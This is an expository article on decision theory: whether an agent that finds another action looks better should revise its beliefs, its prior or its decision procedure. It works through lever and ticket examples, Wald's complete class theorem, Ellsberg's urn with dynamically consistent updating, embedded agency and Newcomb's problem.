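# Revising an agent's beliefs or its decision procedure when another action looks better

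## What can be at fault when another action looks better

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is uncertain of their outcomes. An agent here is anything that acts on beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard advice is to hold degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and to take the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An agent that follows this advice may still find that another action looks better than the one it chose or is about to choose. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether the agent should then change its beliefs, the starting point from which it reached them, or the rule it uses to turn beliefs into actions, though sometimes it should change none of these.

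### The parts of an agent

An agent has four relevant parts. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence under discussion. Its way of updating determines how those probabilities change when evidence arrives. Its preferences rank the outcomes. Its decision procedure is the rule or program that turns beliefs and preferences into an action. Abram Demski's essay *coherent care* defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions, where a decision-point consists of the agent's beliefs and preferences and the actions open to it. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

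The usual way of updating is conditioning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the agent sets to zero the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The new probability of X after evidence E is therefore P(X and E) / P(E). If the agent thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another before the evidence, it still does afterwards.

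Conditioning leaves the prior unchanged. To replace the prior, an agent specifies new starting probabilities and then conditions them on whatever evidence it has. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, separates the two operations by dividing a state of belief into what the agent fully believes and a "confirmational commitment", a function that gives a probability judgment for every body of full belief the agent might come to hold. Learning a fact changes the full beliefs but not the function. If the function changes, the agent may draw different probability judgments from the same facts. Levi holds that agents should often review these functions, though the functions are neither true nor false, so an agent cannot choose between them simply by asking which one is in error.

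### Two levers and five diagnoses

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever pays 5. The right lever pays 10 if the machine is good and 0 if it is not. The agent cares only about the expected payoff, and it assigns probability 0.4 to the machine being good. The right lever's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent pulls the left lever and collects 5. It would be indifferent between the levers if the probability were 0.5. An inspector then opens the machine, finds that it is good, and reports that the right lever would have paid 10.

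The agent may just have been unlucky. If the machine's condition is drawn independently at each pull, and 0.4 is the true chance of "good", then the agent made the better bet and has nothing to repair. Over a hundred pulls, the left lever brings 500 and the right lever about 400. People find it hard to set the outcome aside when judging a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3, and told them the odds the decision maker had faced. One physician chose a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. With monetary gambles, subjects thought less of the decision maker's reasoning when the option not chosen had turned out well, as it did for the agent at the levers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations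 of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the medical experiment with 692 participants, found the bias again.

An outcome can still carry information about the next decision. Baron and Hershey use the example of a deck of cards. Someone who doesn't know the proportion of red cards learns about it by drawing, while someone who knows the deck is ordinary, and puts each card back, learns nothing. The machine may resemble the unknown deck. If its condition never changes, conditioning on the report raises the probability of "good" from 0.4 to 1, and the right lever is worth 10 on the next pull. Suppose instead that the machine keeps its condition from one pull to the next with probability s, and otherwise takes a new condition that is good with probability 0.4. After the report, the chance of "good" at the next pull is s + 0.4(1 − s). This exceeds 0.5, which justifies switching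 levers, when s is greater than 1/6. The earlier pull was still not a mistake, and if the agent's prior covers the whole run of pulls, it already determines how much the report should count.

A third possibility is that the prior was wrong from the start. Suppose the agent overlooked a maintenance record showing that seven in ten such machines are good when it settled on 0.4. With a prior of 0.7, the right lever is worth 7, so pulling left was an error given the evidence the agent already had. The record, which predates the report, justifies replacing the prior. If the agent replaced the prior because of the report, it would risk counting the same evidence twice.

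To see the effect of double counting, suppose the inspector is replaced by a weaker source of evidence, a lamp that lights half the time on a good machine and 40% of the time on one that is not. If the lamp lights, conditioning raises the agent's probability that the machine is good from 0.4 to about 0.45. The right lever is then worth about 4.5, and left is still the better pull. But if the agent adopts 0.45 as its prior and conditions on the same signal again, its probability rises to 0.51 and it pulls right.

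The blog post *good if make prior after data instead of before* grants this objection for textbook examples but argues that in real problems, where the truth is rarely just "good" or "bad", refusing to change the prior after seeing the data often ends in tragedy. *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015) quotes the statistician Stephen Senn on the resulting dilemma. People who aren't allowed to go back and change their priors are stuck with ones they now think wrong, but if they are allowed to, they have to explain what prior information the old numbers carried. I. J. Good's solution was to imagine every possible result in advance and choose a prior one could accept whatever happened. This would be quick for the levers but could take a very long time in a serious problem. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi treat checking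 and revising a model as a crucial part of good practice that falls outside Bayesian confirmation theory. If they are right, an agent can never learn from conditioning alone that its prior needs replacing.

Alternatively, the agent's beliefs may be sound and its decision procedure at fault. If an agent put 0.7 on "good" and still pulled left, its procedure would be suspect. It might be choosing by the worst possible outcome, which favours the left lever at any probability of "good" short of certainty, since left guarantees 5 and right could yield nothing. The agent in the example made no such mistake, because at 0.4 the expected values do favour left. Blaming its procedure therefore means rejecting expected value as the standard. One alternative is maximax, which chooses the action with the best possible outcome. It compares 10 with 5 and selects the right lever whenever the probability of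 "good" is above zero.

The last diagnosis concerns the counterfactual, the statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if the agent acted otherwise. The post *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* distinguishes a method of constructing counterfactuals from a method of evaluating them, such as expected utility or maximax. An agent can therefore apply a good evaluation method to badly constructed counterfactuals. The inspector examined the machine with the right lever at rest. Suppose that pulling the lever strains a worn spring, so that even a good machine pays only 3 to anyone who tries it. The report that right "would have paid 10" is then false, and left was the better lever. The opposite error is harder to catch, because an agent that underrates the right lever never pulls it and so never sees what it pays. *coherent care* describes an agent with an unlucky prior that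 wrongly expects a catastrophe from some action, avoids the action, and so keeps the belief.

The table applies each diagnosis to two later choices: another pull on the inspected machine, and a pull on a new, uninspected machine of the same make. The agent treats the new machine's condition as independent of the inspected machine's.

| Diagnosis | What changes | Inspected machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|---|
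| Bad luck (condition drawn afresh each time) | nothing | left | left |
| Evidence to condition on (condition fixed) | 0.4 becomes 1 for this machine | right | left |
| Wrong prior (condition fixed) | starting probability becomes 0.7 | right | right |
| Faulty procedure | expected value gives way to maximax | right | right |
| Mistaken counterfactual | a good machine's payout drops from 10 to 3 | left | left |

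Conditioning can be distinguished from replacing the prior on the new machine, but not on the inspected machine, where 0.4 and 0.7 both become 1 once the agent knows the machine is good. A new prior can't be distinguished from a new procedure in either column.

### Where a new prior and a new procedure differ

In a different offer, a seller has two tickets for sale at 6 each before anyone inspects the new machine. One pays 10 if the machine is good, and the other pays 10 if it is not.

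| Purchase | Machine good | Machine not good |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "good" | +4 | −6 |
| Ticket on "not good" | −6 | +4 |
| Both tickets | −2 | −2 |

The agent with prior 0.7 values the ticket on "good" at 7 and the ticket on "not good" at 3, so it buys only the ticket on "good". The agent that kept its prior of 0.4 and switched to maximax judges each ticket separately and sees a possible gain of 4 in each, so it buys both, paying 12 for a certain return of 10.

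By expected value, the ticket on "good" is worth its price only if the probability of "good" is at least 0.6, and the ticket on "not good" only if that probability is at most 0.4. No single prior supports both purchases, although every prior above 0.5 supports pulling the right lever. So the new procedure imitated a change of prior at the levers and imitates none at the ticket table. (Which rules behave as if they had a prior is the subject of a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947.)

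The sure loss depends on the agent judging each ticket singly. The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) identifies this assumption as the Package Principle: if an agent ought to pay one price for one bet and another price for a second, it ought to pay the sum for the pair. A maximax agent that considered the pair as a whole would see a loss of 2 in every case and stop at one ticket. A defender of maximax could therefore keep the rule and drop the principle. An expected-value agent with a proper prior needs no such defence, because its valuations of the two tickets always add up to 10, so it will never pay 12 for them.

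A certain loss does not by itself show whether an agent's beliefs or its decision procedure is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case in which an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. The agent pays $75 and $30 for two tickets that together return $100, so it loses $5 whatever happens. The fault in that case is in the agent's beliefs, because its credences sum to more than 1. The maximax agent's probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, sum to 1, so they are not at fault.

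### Alternatives seen before acting

In the lever example, the better action became apparent only after the pull. For an alternative to look better before the agent acts, two calculations must disagree, because an agent with one set of beliefs and one way of calculating would choose whichever action came out best. An adviser may assign a probability of 0.7 where the agent assigns 0.4, or the agent may get one answer when it compares single actions and another when it compares whole policies. Luck cannot be at fault here, because nothing has happened yet.

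An agent that judges its choice in hindsight can also miss a better alternative that was clear beforehand. Suppose the machine's builder reads the agent's program in advance and makes the machine good only if the program will pull the right lever. An agent whose program pulls left gets a machine that is not good and collects 5. It then learns from the inspector's report that pulling right would have paid nothing, so its choice looks correct, even though an agent whose program pulls right collects 10.

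This is a Newcomblike problem, meaning that something in the world depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice. The main decision theories differ on such problems. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the action with the highest expected value conditional on taking that action. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, it follows the policy that is best according to its prior, without first conditioning on its observations.

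Pulling a lever has no effect on what the builder has already done, so a CDT agent that puts 0.4 on "good" pulls left. An EDT agent treats pulling right as conclusive evidence of a good machine, so it values the right lever at 10. A UDT agent compares the plans as they stood before the builder read anything and also pulls right. EDT and UDT can recommend different actions when the agent observes something relevant before it chooses, since an EDT agent conditions on the observation and a UDT agent does not. The drawback of not conditioning, as *coherent care* points out, is that computing what UDT recommends requires a prior, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs (plus causal information, for CDT).

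### Agents inside the world they act on

The builder can read the program because the program is part of the world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the general situation with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and he is not part of it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. An embedded agent, like Emmy, has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly contrasts embedded agents with "decoupled" agents, which leave their own policy out of their model of the environment. Its embedded agents predict both their own actions and what they will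 observe, so what they know about themselves can inform their predictions about others. At the levers, such an agent could use its own likely choice to estimate what the builder did.

Designing a program for the lever machine is easy. *coherent care* treats a decision problem, from the designer's side, as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world. The designer feeds in a left-puller and gets 5, then a right-puller and gets 10, and installs the right-puller without examining their own way of choosing.

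An embedded agent has to make the comparison using the same procedure it has come to doubt. It may also know that procedure well enough to predict its own choice, in which case "if I pulled right" describes something it is sure will not happen. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* describes an agent whose procedure permits only one choice. An outside analyst can still ask how a different choice would have scored, but from the agent's position only one choice is consistent with the facts. Demski and Garrabrant show that certain formal agents can even prove that if they take the better action, they get nothing, and so reject it. The proved statement is true only because the agent never takes that action.

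The agent can still change the procedure that will choose its later actions, and an action that does this is called self-modification. (Such changes can also come from outside. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, models environments that alter an agent's sensors, actuators or learning function, as a virus might rewrite a program's code.) Like any other action, self-modification happens at a particular time and has effects, and the old procedure has to select it. If the left-puller rewrites itself as a right-puller before the builder reads its program, the machine will be good and the agent will collect 10. If it does so an hour after the reading, the machine is already not good, and the agent will earn nothing instead of the 5 it would have earned with the old procedure.

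## Revising beliefs under a fixed rule, 1947 to 2009

On the classical view of rational choice, an agent always maximises expected utility, and experience changes only its beliefs. (Expected utility is expected value with each outcome measured by how strongly the agent prefers it, which need not be proportional to money.) If another action comes to look better, it is because the agent's probabilities have changed. One argument for this view is that any other rule either does needless harm, like buying both tickets, which lost 2 in every case, or leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility with some prior. Abraham Wald gave the argument its mathematical form.

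### Wald's theorem

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered a statistician who must act on data without knowing which state of the world produced them. A decision function is a policy that assigns an action to every set of data the statistician might see. Its risk in a state is its expected loss if that state is the true one. Wald called a policy a Bayes solution if it minimises the average risk under some prior over the states. He proved that, under weak conditions, for any other policy there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no greater in any state.

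The result is sharper when there are finitely many states, observations and actions, the agent can randomise, and its payoff depends only on the true state and its action. One policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. A policy is admissible if no available policy dominates it. For this finite case, Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that every admissible policy is optimal for some prior, and that every policy that is optimal for a prior that gives every state positive probability is admissible. The second claim holds because a policy that dominated the optimal one would do better in a state with positive probability and no worse elsewhere, so it would have higher expected utility under that prior, contradicting the first policy's optimality.

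Demski's essay *Complete Class* (2018) gives an example with two states and four actions. One action is dominated by the other three, so it can be ignored. Those three can be plotted as the points (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), with utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and utility in state 2 on the vertical axis. Tossing a fair coin to choose between (1, 10) and (10, 1) gives an expected utility of 5.5 in each state, which dominates (2, 2). The admissible policies are the points on the line segment from (1, 10) to (10, 1).

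The proof for two states uses the same kind of graph. Because the agent can randomise, the set of points it can reach is convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let A be an admissible point. The points that would dominate A fill the quadrant above and to the right of it, and the agent can reach none of them. A straight line can always be drawn between two convex sets that do not overlap, and here the line passes through A. It consists of the points (x, y) where w₁x + w₂y equals its value at A, and no reachable point has a higher value. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit upwards and to the right, and all of it lies on or beyond the line. Dividing w₁ and w₂ by their sum turns them into probabilities. If the agent uses these as its prior, no point it can reach has a higher expected utility than A.

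In Demski's example, the coin toss at (5.5, 5.5) lies in the middle of an edge, so only one line supports it, corresponding to a prior of ½ on each state. Many lines support the choice at the corner (1, 10), one for every prior that gives state 1 a probability of ½ or less.

An agent that ignores probabilities and picks the policy with the best worst case tosses the coin, since 5.5 in both states beats a worst case of 1 or 2. An expected-utility agent with an even prior is also willing to toss it. In this problem, then, the agent's behavior doesn't show whether it switched to the worst-case procedure or to an even prior.

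### Limits of the theorem

The theorem gives a separate prior for each problem. Suppose the actions are instead worth (0, 9) and (3, 0) in states 1 and 2. The worst-case agent takes the (0, 9) action with probability ¼, which gives it 2.25 in both states, and the only prior that makes this choice optimal puts ¾ on state 1. An agent that acts as if the probability of state 1 is ½ in one problem and ¾ in another, with no evidence in between, is not maximising expected utility with any fixed beliefs. As with the levers and the tickets, a second choice can reveal a difference in procedure that the first does not.

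With infinitely many states, the theorem's link between admissible policies and priors can fail. Duanmu and Roy note that an admissible policy need not be optimal for any prior when the unknown quantity ranges over ordinary Euclidean space. Statisticians have restored the link with limits of Bayes solutions, or with "improper" priors whose total probability is infinite, but Charles Stein showed that a limit of Bayes solutions may be neither admissible nor Bayes. Duanmu and Roy restore it by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities. Some problems with infinitely many actions have no admissible policy at all. For example, if an agent must name a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and then loses that amount, it would always have lost less by naming half that number.

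The theorem also assumes utilities, so it cannot explain why an agent should have a utility function, as *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects. *Complete Class* answers that one can start with only a ranking of the options within each state and derive utilities from further conditions on preference, though critics can dispute those conditions too.

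For agents that other agents can inspect, the assumption about payoffs matters most. If a referee imposes a fine of 10 for tossing a coin, the coin toss in Demski's example yields −4.5 in each state, and the action worth 2 in both states becomes admissible because nothing dominates it. Yet it is not optimal under any prior. If state 1 has probability p, the other two actions have expected payoffs of 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p, and the larger of these is always at least 5.5. The proof fails because the set of reachable points is no longer convex. Wald's framework cannot represent the fine, which depends on how the agent chose as well as on what it chose, or payoffs that depend on a prediction of the agent's choice.

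### Beliefs and preferences behind the same choices

Even an agent that does maximise expected utility may leave an observer unsure of its prior. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why. Expected utility is a sum of products, one for each state, and in each product a probability multiplies a utility. For any positive weight w,

p × u = (p × w) × (u / w).

So one can multiply each state's probability by a weight specific to that state, divide every utility in that state by the same weight, and leave every policy's expected utility unchanged. If the new probabilities do not sum to 1, dividing each by their total corrects this without changing how the policies rank. The table shows this for the actions (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2), with a weight of ⅔ for state 1 and 4⁄3 for state 2.

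| Utilities with a prior of ½ and ½ | Utilities with a prior of ⅓ and ⅔ | Expected utility on either description |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | (1.5, 7.5) | 5.5 |
| (10, 1) | (15, 0.75) | 5.5 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) | 2 |

The right weights can turn any prior without zeros into any other. If the agent started to prefer (10, 1) to (1, 10), an observer could equally well say that it had come to think state 1 more likely or that its beliefs were unchanged and it had come to care more about what happens in state 1.

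Economists usually settle the matter by stipulating that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli stresses that the standard axioms of choice do not imply this convention. His example is two currencies that trade one for one in one state and two for one in the other. The same choices lead to different probabilities for the agent depending on which currency is treated as having constant value.

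More evidence would help if the agent could influence which state occurs. On the left-hand description, a payoff worth 2 has that value in both states, so an agent sure of receiving it has no reason to prefer one state to the other. On the right-hand description, the same payoff is worth 3 in state 1 and 1.5 in state 2, so the agent would make some effort to bring about state 1. Baccelli reports a widespread view that choices can identify beliefs only in cases like this, but he argues that some models which depart from expected utility allow identification without any such influence. The difficulty arises only for observers who must rely on choices alone, since an agent that can examine its own probabilities has another source of evidence.

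### When the best plan stops looking best

An expected-utility agent that conditions on its evidence has no quarrel with its earlier plans. Suppose it will learn whether some event E has occurred and then act. The expected utility of a policy is

P(E) × (expected utility given E) + P(not E) × (expected utility given not E).

The agent's action after learning E affects only the term of a policy's expected utility that contains P(E), and an agent that conditions on E ranks its actions by that term alone. The action that belongs to the best policy is therefore still the best action after the agent learns E. Economists call this property dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, prove a converse for expected-utility preferences. They show that conditioning is the only way of updating that keeps optimal plans optimal without letting the updated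 beliefs depend on which options are available. They regard this as the main justification for conditioning.

Plan and action can disagree if the agent has no single prior. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent may bet on red or on black for a single draw, and a winning bet pays 1. Whichever bet the agent makes, a yellow ball pays 0 in one version of the offer and 1 in the other.

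An agent who treats every composition of the urn as possible can calculate each bet's expected value under each composition and judge the bet by the lowest value. This rule is called maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized it in 1989.

| Yellow pays | Bet | Worst composition | Expected value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | any | ⅓ |
| 0 | black | no black balls | 0 |
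| 1 | red | no yellow balls | ⅓ |
| 1 | black | any | ⅔ |

The agent bets on red when yellow pays 0 and on black when yellow pays 1, and many people have the same preferences. In each version it takes the bet whose chance of winning it knows. No single prior makes both preferences strict, because the payment on yellow is the same for both bets within each version. An expected-utility agent would ignore that payment, compare the probabilities of red and black, and reach the same answer in both versions.

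Suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it bets, and conditions every one of its priors on what it learns. If the ball is yellow, the bet makes no difference. If it is not, and the urn holds b black balls, the probability of red is now 30 / (30 + b), which lies between ⅓ (if b is 60) and 1 (if b is 0). The probability of black lies between 0 and ⅔. The agent judges each bet by its worst case, which is ⅓ for red and 0 for black, so it bets on red in both versions. In the version where yellow pays 1, it had planned to bet on black.

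If yellow pays 1, the plan to bet on black is worth ⅔ in advance, but an agent that foresees its reversal knows it will bet on red, which is worth ⅓. It would therefore pay any amount less than ⅓ to avoid hearing a true and relevant announcement. This approach, in which the agent predicts its later choices and treats them as a constraint, goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, and it does not remove the conflict between the agent's plan and its later preference.

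Once the agent has heard "not yellow", everything that can still happen is identical in the two versions. An agent that looks only at what can still happen must bet on the same colour in both, so it cannot carry out both plans. To remove the conflict, it must either give up one of the plans or let its choice depend on what a yellow ball would have paid.

### Replacing the priors

Hanany and Klibanoff discuss a 2003 model by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider in which the agent conditions every prior and never reverses a plan. The set of priors must be "rectangular", which means that if one prior in the set gives some probability to "not yellow", and another gives some probability to red once yellow is ruled out, the set must also contain a prior that has both probabilities.

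In the urn example, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from ⅓ to 1. A rectangular set contains every combination of the two. With such a set, when yellow pays 1, a bet on black is worth 0 in its worst case, where the ball is certain to be red, and a bet on red is worth ⅓ in its worst case. The agent now plans to bet on red in both versions, and later does so.

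The agent has replaced accurate priors with inaccurate ones so that its plans would match its later choices. It knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, but some of the combined priors give red a probability of only 1/9 and others give it a probability of 1. Rectangular sets are more natural where the agent is unsure about each stage separately.

### Fitting beliefs to the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original priors and the plans, and change how the agent updates. The agent conditions only some of the priors, chosen so that the plan remains optimal. It first finds the priors under which the planned action is at least as good as every alternative that has the same payoff if E does not occur. The updated set must include at least one of these. It may also include any other prior under which the planned action does at least as well, after conditioning, as it does under that one.

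In the urn example, the agent planned to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1. The most cautious version of the method keeps as many priors as it can. If yellow pays 0, it keeps the compositions with at most 30 black balls. Red is then worth at least ½ and black might be worth 0, so the agent bets on red as planned. If yellow pays 1, the method keeps the compositions with at least 30 black balls. Black is then worth at least ½ and red might be worth only ⅓, so the agent bets on black, also as planned.

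An agent could carry out both plans by believing that there are exactly 30 black balls, which would make it indifferent between red and black. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this no longer works when another option is available. Suppose the agent may also choose a hedge that pays 0.6 on red or black, with yellow paying the same as before. In advance, the hedge is worth 0.2 if yellow pays 0 and 0.6 if yellow pays 1, so the original plans are still best. After "not yellow", the hedge pays 0.6 for certain. For red to be at least as good as the hedge, the agent must believe that there are at most 20 black balls. For black to be at least as good, it must believe that there are at least 45. The same evidence must therefore lead to beliefs in the two versions that have no composition in common.

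This result is awkward for the view that beliefs should depend on evidence. Neither the payment on yellow nor the presence of a hedge carries any information about the urn, but each changes what the agent concludes about the number of black balls. The agent must also find its best plan before it can work out what to believe, so it can't use its updated beliefs to check that plan. Hanany and Klibanoff themselves remark that one may see dynamic consistency as a kind of rationalisation, since such updating supports choices already made.

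They defend the dependence as unavoidable, proving that no way of updating a set of priors can keep every optimal plan optimal while ignoring the available options. They also argue that consistency protects the agent from choices that leave it worse off whatever happens, and from paying to avoid information. The protection is limited, because they prove that no such method can guarantee that a plan that was strictly best in advance will stay strictly best. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach beyond worst-case reasoning to a wider family of preferences, including some based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for computing the updated sets.

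### Changing how the agent chooses

The agent could instead keep its beliefs and change its decision procedure. The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that an agent whose preferences are not separable across events should not ignore the rest of the problem when it evaluates its remaining options. The agent has consumed the risks that came to nothing, but they can still be relevant. It therefore attaches to each remaining option whatever it would have received had the event not occurred, and ranks the resulting packages by its original preferences. Machina worked with known probabilities, and he and Schmeidler later extended the idea to bets like Ellsberg's. If yellow would have paid 1, betting on black is still worth ⅔ and betting on red ⅓, so the agent bets on black.

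The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar result in 1990 with what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it adopted that plan, even if it would choose differently when facing the situation afresh. Such an agent obtains the full ⅔ and need not pay anyone to keep it from hearing the news. An obvious objection is that if the agent has conditioned all its priors and still judges by the worst case, it must bet on black while valuing that bet at 0 and the alternative at ⅓. A defender can reply that these valuations come from the procedure the agent gave up when it resolved to follow the plan, but the agent then needs some other account of what it now prefers.

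Machina's agent has such an account, because its present preferences already favour black. But those preferences do not correspond to ordinary beliefs about the ball. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, in general, no set of probabilities for red and black alone yields these preferences under worst-case reasoning. The repair therefore changes the agent's decision procedure, and one cannot redescribe it as a change in what the agent believes once yellow is ruled out.

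All of these agents bet on black, but they can respond differently to an offer they did not foresee. Suppose yellow would have paid 1, the agent has heard "not yellow", and someone now offers it a sure 0.6 in place of its bet on black.

- The most cautious of Hanany and Klibanoff's agents has already narrowed its priors to compositions with at least 30 black balls. It values the bet at ½ and accepts. If it had known of the offer from the start, it would have narrowed them to at least 45 and had no reason to switch.
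- Machina's agent compares a package worth 0.6 in advance with one worth ⅔, and declines.
- McClennen's agent has a plan that does not mention the offer. It has to decide whether being resolute means keeping the bet or making the plan it would have made had it known.

### Whether the urn choices are rational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts the Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs or an aversion to information. Strotz's agent shows the aversion to information, since it pays to avoid the announcement. Agents that stick to their plans have no need to do this, but they are sensitive to sunk costs, since their choice between red and black depends on a payment that can no longer occur.

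Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that these implications reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. Hanany and Klibanoff identify three conditions in tension: the agent should still want to follow its plans after news arrives, its choices should depend only on what can still happen, and it should care only about which outcome it gets in each state, not about when it learns the state. Together with standard assumptions, these conditions imply expected utility and conditioning, so an agent with Ellsberg's preferences has to violate at least one of them. On this view, refusing information is a reasonable precaution for an agent that expects its later self to act against its present wishes, as a person might leave their credit card at home.

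Siniscalchi explains the odd behaviour in his reply, but does not show that an agent should want the preferences that cause it. An agent could avoid the trade-off by adopting a single prior under which black and yellow are equally likely. Red and black would then each have a probability of ⅓ before the announcement and ½ after "not yellow", so the agent would be indifferent between them throughout, and no news could make it change its plan. It would also have to treat a chance it knows to be ⅓ exactly like a chance it knows only to be between 0 and ⅔.

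## Newcomb's problem and the argument from regret, 1969 to 2024

In a Newcomblike problem, such as the one with the builder who reads the agent's program, the agent's choice is evidence about the state of the world, whereas a bet on Ellsberg's urn is not evidence about the colour of the ball. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

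### Two boxes

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A day earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this and believes the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

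Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the expected values for an EDT agent:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Since its choice cannot alter the contents, a CDT agent uses the same probability q that the million is there for both choices:

- one box: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

For the CDT agent, taking both boxes has an expected payoff 1,000 higher whatever q is, so nothing it could learn about the predictor's accuracy would change its choice. The EDT agent would take both boxes only if it thought the predictor was right less than 50.05% of the time. The two agents can agree on every fact about the boxes and still choose differently, so their disagreement must lie in their decision procedures.

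Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which answer was right. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### What the other choice would have paid

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, so looking back on the choice does not settle their dispute. The table shows the usual outcomes, in which the predictor was right.

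| What the agent did and found | Other choice, with the contents held fixed | Other choice, with the prediction changing to match |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box, found 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Took both, found 1,000 in all | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, the one-boxer would have had 1,000 more by taking both, and the two-boxer would have had nothing by taking only one. On this reading, the one-boxer made a mistake despite ending up with a million, and the two-boxer, who ended up with 1,000, did not. The other reading reverses both verdicts. Philosophers call it "backtracking" because it changes the past to fit the supposed choice.

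Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, base causal decision theory on what would happen if the agent performed each act, and they exclude backtracking. *Two-boxing is irrational* allows them to stipulate this exclusion but doubts that it matches ordinary English. For example, someone who insists on eight hours' sleep and got up at eight can truthfully say that if they had got up at six, they would have gone to bed at ten.

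A one-boxer who prefers the backtracking reading faces another difficulty about regret. Arntzenius (2007) considers an EDT agent, Mary, who plays for smaller sums, with 1 in the visible box and either 0 or 10 in the other. The predictor is 90% reliable, so Mary values taking one box at 9 and taking both at 2. She types in her choice, then sees the contents before anyone acts on it. If the other box is empty, she now values taking both at 1 and taking one at 0. If it holds 10, she values taking both at 11 and taking one at 10. Mary chose one box even though she knew beforehand that she would prefer both whatever she saw.

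Arntzenius thinks this is irrational. His principle, Weak Desire Reflection, requires that an agent's present valuation of an act equal the average of the valuations it expects to have after conditioning on new evidence. He compares the later self to a friend who shares the agent's beliefs and preferences, learns more, and may only give advice, which the agent should surely take. A one-boxer can answer that the friend would advise everyone to take both boxes, and that most people who would follow this advice have an empty box in front of them.

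### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The simple argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Million in the box | 99 players with 1,000,000 each | 1 player with 1,001,000 |
| Box empty | 1 player with 0 | 99 players with 1,000 each |
| Average | 990,000 | 11,000 |

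David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because their boxes were already empty when they chose. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe complains that the comparison is unfair because her rival had more money in front of her. The rows of the table support Chloe, since two-boxers always get 1,000 more than one-boxers with the same contents in front of them. Gibbard and Harper conclude that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be "richly rewarded".

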